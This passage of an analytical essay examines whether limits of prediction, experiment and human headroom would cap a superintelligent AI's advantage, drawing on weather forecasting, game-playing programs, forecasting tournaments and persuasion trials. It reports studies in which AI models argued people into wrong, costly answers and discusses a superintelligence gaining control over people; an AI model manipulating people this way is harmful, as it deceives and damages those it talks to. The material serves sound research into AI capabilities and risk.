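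In early October Hurricane Isaias struck Florida near Destin. Conventional models had at first predicted that it would go towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had pointed to the right part of Florida from the beginning, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). A week before the storm formed, DeepMind's model had also shown that one might, The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports. One storm proves little, and the center's operations chief told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so the average gain of a day is better evidence.

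That gain came from useful information that conventional forecasts had left in the existing measurements, not from a new kind of satellite, so human forecasters and their physics-based software were not at the limit. A sceptic can correctly reply that the field's most successful advance in years moved the horizon by only one day. But three-day forecasts are so far inside the two-week limit that they could improve much more without showing whether the limit exists.

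A storm's strength is harder to predict than its path, partly because of missing data. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours off Mexico's Pacific coast. *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (Kieu, 2026) explains that such changes depend on details that the global records used to train AI models don't capture. Direct measurements are sparse over the open ocean, and satellites can't scan the complete three-dimensional structure of every hurricane at once. Computer simulations can fill the gaps, but they contain errors. More measurements from aircraft and buoys might therefore improve forecasts more than a better model would.

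### Chaos in people

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument about chaos to human behaviour. They report that individual neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically, though each can also behave regularly. If chaos in the brain amplifies tiny disturbances from the scale of atoms, then some of what people do is unpredictable for any observer, because quantum physics doesn't allow perfect measurement of atoms. A superintelligence would then find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person, because it couldn't foresee how the person would respond to everything it said.

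Heninger and Johnson call it an open question whether this amplification continues through the whole brain, all the way from atoms to behaviour. They think some important aspects of behaviour are probably unpredictable, but many others seem predictable in ordinary life. Most people will go to work on Monday, answer when someone says their name, and refuse to sell their house for a dollar. Sotala cites studies in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did.

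Heninger and Johnson also concede that the statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its exact course can't. In the system that repeatedly replaces x with x² − 1.9, no one can predict the value of x an hour from now, but it will certainly be between −2 and 2. Forecasters can estimate well how many July days in Madrid will be dry in 2031, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on 14 July. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

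Statistics are enough for many purposes. An advertiser who knows that 2 per cent of a million readers will buy a product can expect about 20,000 sales without knowing who will buy it. A plan that depends on what a particular official decides on a particular day is much more vulnerable to chaos.

### Long-range plans

Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting to support their claim that AI's advantage shrinks as plans reach further ahead. They assume that the world is sensitive to small differences, so that beyond some point in the future even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Their argument doesn't depend on the world being chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

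In the earlier temperature example, suppose one forecaster starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and a weaker one starts with an error of 0.4. Both errors double every two days until they reach 3.2 degrees, where a guess from past records would be just as accurate.

| Days ahead | Weaker forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
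| 6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

As questions get harder to predict, a better forecaster's advantage first grows and then disappears. Barak and Edelman quote related advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. He tells forecasters not to waste effort on "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well, or on "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer. The time of tomorrow's sunrise is clocklike, and the winner of the American presidential election of 2100 is cloud-like. Effort is useful for the questions in between. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI systems to be much better than people at engineering but to have little advantage at running companies or countries. They support this with data on the test scores of chief executives and politicians.

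Barak and Edelman's claim depends on how much of the distant future is cloud-like. Weather varies around averages that change slowly, whereas technology and wealth accumulate. Money invested at 7 per cent a year grows to about 7.6 times the original sum after 30 years, whatever happens on individual days. Anyone can follow a trend as simple as compound interest, so it gives a clever planner no advantage, as a defender of the claim could point out. It is less clear that cleverness gives no advantage in choosing which unproven technology to invest in. People make such choices badly very often, and nobody knows how much of that error a better mind could remove.

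### Acting without predicting

An agent can also control things that it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. In a chaotic system, frequent measurements can replace a very precise one. Errors in the x² − 1.9 example double about every 1.25 seconds on average. If an observer measures x once, to the nearest millimetre, the error grows to half a metre in about 11 seconds. Measuring again every two seconds typically keeps the error to about 3 millimetres or less, for as long as the measurements continue.

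Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because it amplifies small pushes as well as small errors. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send a spacecraft called ISEE-3, which had little fuel left, to meet a comet. They still needed an engine, and good short-range predictions to know which way to push. This reply therefore works only where an agent can act on the system often and strongly enough, which nobody can do with a hurricane.

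Most long projects rely on replanning. A captain on a two-week ocean crossing doesn't need a two-week forecast, because a forecast for the next few days is enough to choose the next part of the route. In 1961 no one could have listed the problems that engineers would have to solve to land people on the Moon, but the engineers solved them as they came up, and the first landing took place in 1969. Being good at each short step can therefore be enough to reach a distant goal.

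Barak and Edelman have a partial answer to this. In their scenario, people have AI tools for short-range work, so they can also replan quickly and well. If the advantage comes from working in short steps, an AI system with long-range goals may have no more of it than its human opponents do. The disagreement is then less about chaos than about whether people who use such tools can keep up with a system that acts entirely on its own.

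Another reply, from Sotala, is that people may be far from the limits of prediction. Some people are certainly further from them than others. The best amateur forecasters of political events were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. Sotala adds that a field's predictability depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork and intuition until meteorologists developed a good theory, though the atmosphere was just as chaotic afterwards.

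### When someone has to run the experiment

Sometimes the information is missing because nobody has done the experiment. In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, gave that name to the belief that enough intelligence can solve such problems by thought alone. He argued that no mind could discover how the human body works just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to run more experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the living cells being studied.

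A clinical trial shows how strict this requirement can be. Suppose 50 per cent of patients recover with the standard treatment, and researchers want to know whether a new drug raises that to 55 per cent. They give each treatment to n patients. By the usual standards, they want at most a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula is

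n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recovery rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. With 0.50 and 0.55 it gives

n = 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

So the trial needs about 3,120 patients. If hospitals can enrol 100 a month, enrolment takes about two and a half years, plus the time needed to see who recovers. Because results vary by chance from patient to patient, no analyst, however clever, can tell from the recovery rates of 100 patients whether the drug caused a 5-point difference.

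But the figure of 1,560 applies to one drug and one trial design, and a better scientist could change both. A trial of a drug that raised recovery from 50 to 60 per cent would need only about 385 patients per group, and a trial of one that raised it to 75 per cent would need about 55. A solver that understood the disease well enough to invent a much better drug would therefore need a much smaller trial to show that it worked.

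Better design can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, even when the drug stays the same. If researchers could predict half of the variation in patients' outcomes from their medical records, they could adjust for it and would need roughly half as many patients. In a stable, long-lasting illness, each patient can try both treatments at different times, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. Researchers can also check the results as they arrive and stop early if the answer is clear.

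Researchers can sometimes measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. Those studying HIV, for example, learned to judge drugs by the amount of virus in the blood, so they didn't have to wait to see who became ill or died. But such shortcuts can fail badly. In the late 1980s a large American trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and found that two of them increased deaths, though doctors had good theoretical reasons to expect the opposite. A more intelligent solver might make fewer such mistakes, but it would still need a trial to find out which of its theories were wrong.

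### Learning more from existing data

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) responds to the demand for experiments by suggesting that people make very poor use of the evidence they have. In the story, a civilization of unusually intelligent humans receives a slow series of pictures from another universe and works out much of that universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky adds that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame.

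Thinking of a theory is much easier than showing that it is true. For a falling apple, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by less than one part in a billion, while a webcam can distinguish positions only to about one part in a thousand. A sufficiently imaginative mind could think of relativity after seeing three webcam frames of the apple, but the frames couldn't provide evidence for it over Newton's theory. Yudkowsky says only that such a mind would be considering relativity, perhaps not as its leading theory.

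The story's point about wasted evidence is better supported. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers go cold and numb, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Hardly anyone had read both groups of papers. He proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. A solver that had read every paper could look for millions of such connections, although people would still have to test the promising ones.

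The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred hundreds of papyrus scrolls in a library at Herculaneum, leaving them so fragile that unrolling them destroys them. X-ray scans showed the layers inside, but the ink was almost invisible. By early 2024, three students had trained software to recognize the faint texture that ink leaves on papyrus and had used it to read more than 2,000 letters of text in one scroll, text that had seemed permanently lost.

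Sotala makes the related point that feedback can also come from old records, in reply to critics who say that an AI system would have to learn slowly by interacting with the world. Chess players improve by studying published games, guessing each of a grandmaster's moves before looking at it. Similarly, an AI system could test its ideas about people against the vast amount of recorded conversation online. This works only for questions that the records answer, and they can't show how people would react to something that has never happened.

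Computation can also replace measurement when scientists know the relevant laws well. Boeing tested about 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, but only about 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, because engineers could by then simulate airflow accurately enough to reject most bad designs. AlphaFold did the same for many protein shapes, using past measurements instead of exact laws. Researchers who want to predict how a new drug will affect an ageing brain have neither laws that exact nor a comparable collection of past results. They could start to build such a collection now, but some of the measurements would take decades, however intelligent the researchers were, because they would have to wait for brains to age.

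## How much room there is above human performance

Premise 3 of the absolute-hardness argument is that a far more capable system would do only slightly better than people. This holds only for tasks with little headroom, meaning a small gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sorts tasks by how much room they seem to leave for improving on human performance. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) People do some tasks almost perfectly. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and Grace guesses that forks are about 95 per cent as good as they can be. On other tasks people fall well short of perfection, but better performance soon becomes intractable, because the computation needed grows too fast or because chaos makes prediction unreliable, as with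 the weather.

Other tasks probably have a lot of room for improvement over human performance. Grace includes tasks where the speed of thinking limits how fast the work gets done, and tasks where people use inefficient methods, as they do in mental arithmetic. Grace also suspects that people often reuse mental abilities meant for something else, such as using intuitions about water to think about a national economy. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room in the areas that matter, but considers the question open.

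It is often hard to tell which kind a task is. Games help because researchers can sometimes calculate perfect play and compare human play with it.

### Perfect play in games

Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise in noughts and crosses, so a computer can find the best move in each one almost instantly. The game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Most ten-year-olds can learn never to lose, so there is no room above human performance.

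Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007, after many years of computing, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that the game is a draw with perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had come close to playing perfectly. He lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1992 he played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33. So an exceptional person can play almost perfectly even when a game has far too many positions for anyone to examine.

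Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating, 2,882, in 2014, while the best programs are rated above 3,600. The programs' ratings come mostly from games against each other, so the two scales don't match exactly, but the gap is certainly several hundred points. Nobody has solved chess, so the rating of a perfect player can only be estimated. In 2011 Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth put it at roughly 3,600 by measuring how the average error per move shrinks as players' ratings rise, then extending the line to zero error. They judged the errors with a program weaker than today's, so the true figure may well be higher. But the best programs now draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, as we would expect if they were close to perfect and perfect play leads to a draw.

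Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the results contradicted expert opinion. For more than a century, experts had believed that a king and two bishops usually can't beat a king and a knight. In 1983 Ken Thompson calculated every position in this five-piece ending and found that the bishops usually win, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight.

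Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on a full-sized board, and nobody expects to solve it at that size. Players can still describe how far they are from perfect play in terms of handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board before the game starts. For decades, professionals guessed how many they would need against a perfect player, whom they called the god of go. They usually said about three, or perhaps four if their lives depended on winning. Hideyuki Fujisawa, a leading Japanese player of the twentieth century, reportedly said that if the god of go knew 100 things, he himself knew about six.

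Then programs overtook people. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, expected to beat DeepMind's AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 in March 2016, but lost 4–1. Around the following New Year, an improved version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, beat that version 89–11. On the scale DeepMind used, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and the best people of the time about 3,600. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave the champion Ke Jie a two-stone head start and still won.

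The professionals' guess of three stones therefore holds up fairly well. An imperfect program could give one of the best players a two-stone handicap, so the gap between the best players and perfect play is at least two stones and may be much larger. The professionals were less accurate about which moves were good. Teachers had long treated an early invasion of the corner as a beginner's mistake, but it became a standard opening once programs began to play it.

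Even the strongest go programs fall short of perfect play. In 2022 researchers trained an attacking program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest go programs that anyone can download. The attacker won more than nine games in ten by leading KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 against a leading program. A perfect player wouldn't have this weakness, so the measured gap between people and programs is only a lower bound on the room above human performance.

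People have also improved since they began to study the programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) graded about 5.8 million moves that professionals had made over 71 years. Move quality barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose. The players had been stuck with mediocre ideas for 65 years, although someone looking at the record in 2015 could easily have concluded that professional play was close to the limit, at least for human beings.

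### Whether games are a fair guide

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They agree that chess programs are so far ahead of people that a person working with one can hardly do better than play its moves. But they attribute this lead to speed, which they think matters for few other tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.

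A rough check against the published results for AlphaGo Zero supports Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The program combined a neural network, which evaluated positions without looking ahead, with a very fast search through possible continuations. Its rating was 5,185 with the search, but only 3,055 when it simply played the network's first choice. The search therefore added more than 2,000 points, and without it the program would have been weaker than the best people.

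However, a machine can play chess well without calculating quickly during the game. In 2024 DeepMind described a network that didn't search through continuations but still reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. It had learned from ten million games in which a strong program had evaluated the moves, and AlphaGo Zero had played about 29 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. A solver with a hundred times as much practice has an advantage even without time pressure.

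That advantage is harder to get outside games. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that mastered chess within hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken more than two decades to develop. The cars also improve with experience, but mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so companies could expand their testing only slowly.

Chess and go also differ from most real problems in that both players can see the whole board, so only the amount of computation prevents perfect play. Someone forecasting an election lacks information that no amount of thought can supply. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this difference. They expect that AI can "blow past human performance", as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they expect that people are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error that even the best possible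 predictor would make with the same information.

They name two such tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the predictions need care to state precisely, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

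### Irreducible error in a forecast

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event a probability p between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the score is (1 − p)², and if it doesn't, the score is p². Lower scores are better.

Suppose that on all the available information, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is

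0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

In general, if the chance is q and the forecast is p,

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which no forecaster with the same information can avoid. The second part comes from the forecaster's own mistake and is only 0.01 in this example. Most of a good forecaster's score on uncertain questions is therefore irreducible, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires.

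Because the second part is small, good forecasters are also hard to compare. On a single question, luck can easily outweigh a difference of 0.01. If every question were like this one, it would take about 320 questions for the expected lead of the forecaster who always said 70 per cent over the other to be as large as the usual margin of error. The contests between professionals and AI described below used about a hundred questions.

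More information lowers the irreducible error. For example, someone forecasting whether a government will survive a confidence vote might see a private count of how members intend to vote. Half the time the count implies a 95 per cent chance of survival, and half the time it implies 45 per cent, so the chance without the count is 70 per cent. With the count, the irreducible error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in the first case and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 in the second. The average is about 0.15, compared with 0.21 without the count. A system that reads more could therefore outperform people who make perfect use of what they have read.

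Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster is near the floor either. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but someone who looks at the clouds first should do better. To find out how much room for improvement there is in political forecasting, we have to see whether some forecaster can beat the best people.

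### Forecasting tournaments

The usual human standard in forecasting is the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *ForecastBench* compares them with AI systems on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the prediction-market questions. The institute, which runs the test, says the results fit equality better than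 an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. They also worked largely alone, though experiments have found that teams forecast better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

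Good Judgment also points out that the systems may be copying the markets. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's estimate, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

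Those figures also give a little evidence about how much forecasts could improve. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had been resolved by August, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083, compared with the market's 0.100. Unless the superforecasters were lucky, at least a sixth of the market's error was avoidable. The superforecasters' own error may already have been as low as possible.

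On 5 September 2026 an AI system won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In early July forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But the cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

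Metaculus has also matched a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. This is a better test because both sides answer the same questions before the answers are known, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Many earlier claims that AI equalled superforecasters came from tests on questions whose answers were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that information about the answers often leaked into those tests. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it, so a negative score means the bots did worse.

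| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20.03 means that when the professionals gave a 70 per cent probability to what happened, the bots typically gave about 57 per cent. At −0.26 the figures would be 70 and 69.8. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The table's interval for that tournament is an estimate calculated from the p-value, and it is wide enough to allow a real lead of several points for either side.

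The best professionals are still ahead of the best bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking in spring 2026. In summer they took six of the top ten, including the first four. Adding weaker bots to a team of bots makes it worse, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since no AI system has clearly beaten trained people at it. The tournaments don't test exactly what they predicted, because they include questions about Tesla's deliveries and the oil price as well as elections and wars. The professionals may also have had help from AI, which top human forecasters already use for research. A person who relies on a strong AI forecaster has more than the "simple automated tools" that the prediction allows.

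### A ceiling or a rising trend

If people are near the irreducible error, we would expect equal scores, because an improving AI system would catch up with them and then be unable to improve further. But a system that still had plenty of room to improve would also score about the same as people at the moment it passed them. The 2026 tournaments can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Alexander proposes waiting to see whether AI forecasting stops improving once it matches the best people. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the human level is special, and perhaps also right about persuasion and research. If it keeps improving far beyond that level, we should expect the same in other skills. In July 2026 he expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. On one of Metaculus's scales, he put the best AI systems at about 31 and the top professionals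 at about 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the systems would reach about 42 by July 2027.

The result may be less clear than that. AI forecasting could stop improving for reasons unrelated to the limits of prediction, such as developers running out of useful training data. It could also settle only a little above the best people, leaving it open to dispute whether the lead was meaningful. And if AI systems do better because they have information that people don't, they will have lowered the minimum achievable error without showing that people used their own information badly. The British company Mantic, for instance, gives its system specialized data that general AI models can't easily access.

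One can also learn something from disagreement between forecasters, without waiting. Two forecasters who are both at the floor and have the same information must give the same probability. If one says 60 per cent and the other says 80, at least one is wrong. Whatever the real chance is, averaging their forecasts gives an expected Brier score lower than the average of their two scores by the square of half the difference between the forecasts, here 0.1² = 0.01. In the spring tournament the professionals outscored the bots on 64 per cent of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams clearly disagreed on some questions and there was some room above both. If they typically disagreed by ten points, however, averaging would gain only 0.0025, so this evidence is consistent with human performance either very close to the floor or far from it.

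Some of the bots' remaining faults look easy to fix. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots still can't read some web pages that people can, and he takes this as a sign that they aren't close to their ceiling. His explanation of how they caught up also suggests that they can improve further. He argues that people use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, while an AI system can do the analysis. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, speed matters in forecasting, though Narayanan and Kapoor say it doesn't in most areas.

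The clearest evidence that forecasters still make avoidable errors comes from questions about AI itself. In a November post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Irreducible error should be unpredictable, so forecasters with no avoidable error left wouldn't keep missing in the same direction. These misses may all be versions of one mistake, since AI abilities tend to improve together, and even good forecasters will sometimes be badly wrong. That could reasonably explain a single bad year, but it becomes less convincing each time the error repeats. The errors don't show that political forecasts have the same fault.

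Nobody has properly compared people and AI on the questions that would be most useful, such as forecasts decades ahead and conditional questions like how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. In tests about a year before Alexander's post, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study whether forecasters can identify causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how likely each outcome was. That would let them measure the irreducible error directly, which nobody can do for a real election.

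### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they criticize earlier tests for not measuring this. In some tests people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others they could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which believing a false argument did cost people money. The researchers paid 888 people to take a ten-question quiz, and paid them extra for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted online with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader whether to argue for the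 right or the wrong answer. They paid the human persuaders for success.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. When a person argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, and when Claude did, it fell by 15.1. Claude was also better at persuading people of right answers, raising accuracy by 12.2 points against 7.8 for human persuaders. Claude's lead over people in how often quiz takers followed its advice started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. Quiz takers who had seen through one of its false arguments became much less likely to follow its advice afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than people overall, though it did better when it argued for wrong answers.

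In this study, an ordinary AI model was about twice as effective as paid human persuaders at leading people into choices that cost them money. It isn't a decisive test of the prediction, because the human persuaders were online workers with no special training. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their interests, but fraud victims usually don't either, so it seems fair to read the prediction as covering such cases.

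In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used much stronger human opponents. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

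The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. AI's lead was 5.6 points over the tournament winners, 5.9 over the canvassers and 8.2 over the ordinary workers. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person in the debates was and found no one who was reliably better than AI.

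Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the system would have written at any point. They began making about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Go professionals improved after studying Go programs, but they had years to do it.

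The next test in the same study bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed. The AI systems had been writing about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, this number predicted persuasiveness very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

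On this evidence, AI doesn't seem to have found arguments that good debaters couldn't think of. It wins by supplying more arguments, faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as one of the minor human limitations they wanted to allow for. But they also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here it accounted for the whole difference between AI and some of the best debaters in the world. Someone who uses AI to persuade people has no reason to slow it down. The speed at which a person can find facts and type them is a human bottleneck, and it held the debaters back more than the limits that people share with every solver.

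In the last part of the study, which measured behaviour, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with the gifts of people who had an unrelated chat. Giving cost people real money, but very little, and the result is open to the objection that Narayanan and Kapoor made to the £20 test. Many people are glad to have given to charity and wouldn't say that anyone had talked them into acting against their interests.

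Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A single conversation may leave little room for anyone to change a stranger's mind permanently, though an AI system could talk to the same person every day.

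Liu and colleagues compared AI with untrained persuaders when listeners faced a real loss. Hackenburg and colleagues used expert persuaders, but their listeners had almost nothing at stake. Neither trial compared AI with professionals at persuading people to do something that would seriously harm them, and an ethics board is unlikely to allow one that does. Fraud records might eventually show whether AI systems are better at this than experienced swindlers.

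## Whether slightly better answers bring a large advantage

Premise 4 of the absolute-hardness argument is that slightly better results bring only a slight advantage. This could be true in one sense of "advantage" and false in the other, because the word can mean doing better than rivals or getting more done in absolute terms. A share trader who reacts a millisecond faster than everyone else may take most of the profit without making the world any richer, while a vaccine that everyone can buy makes the world healthier but puts no one ahead of anyone else.

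### How small edges grow

Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, was rated 3,358, and Magnus Carlsen's best rating was 2,882. The rating system turns the gap of 476 points into an expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

Gwern calculates that the program's chance of winning rises to about 99.8 per cent over a five-game match. The calculation ignores draws, so the program loses 6 per cent of its games and loses the match only if it loses at least three of the five. Draws would make the program even more likely to win the match. If it won 88 per cent of its games and drew the rest, its expected score per game would still be 0.94, but it would fail to win the match only if it drew all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

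A score of 94 per cent is already a large edge, but repetition also magnifies small ones. A player who wins 55 per cent of games wins about 59 per cent of five-game matches, 84 per cent of 101-game matches and more than 99.9 per cent of 1,001-game matches. A single chess game is a long series of decisions, so someone whose moves are slightly better on average can win nearly every game. Small edges add up this way only when there are many rounds and luck varies between them. A general with slightly better judgment who fights only one battle benefits little from it.

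Small differences also grow in long tasks that a single mistake can ruin, like those METR gives to AI agents. A solver that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes ten steps 35 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes them 60 per cent of the time. Gwern thinks scientific careers may work like this, with output depending on motivation times intelligence times creativity, so that modest improvements in each greatly increase output.

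The gap shrinks if people can check a step and try again. With one retry per step, the weaker solver's reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent and the stronger one's from 95 to 99.75 per cent. The weaker solver then finishes all ten steps about 90 per cent of the time, and the stronger one about 98 per cent. Small differences in reliability therefore matter most in work where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

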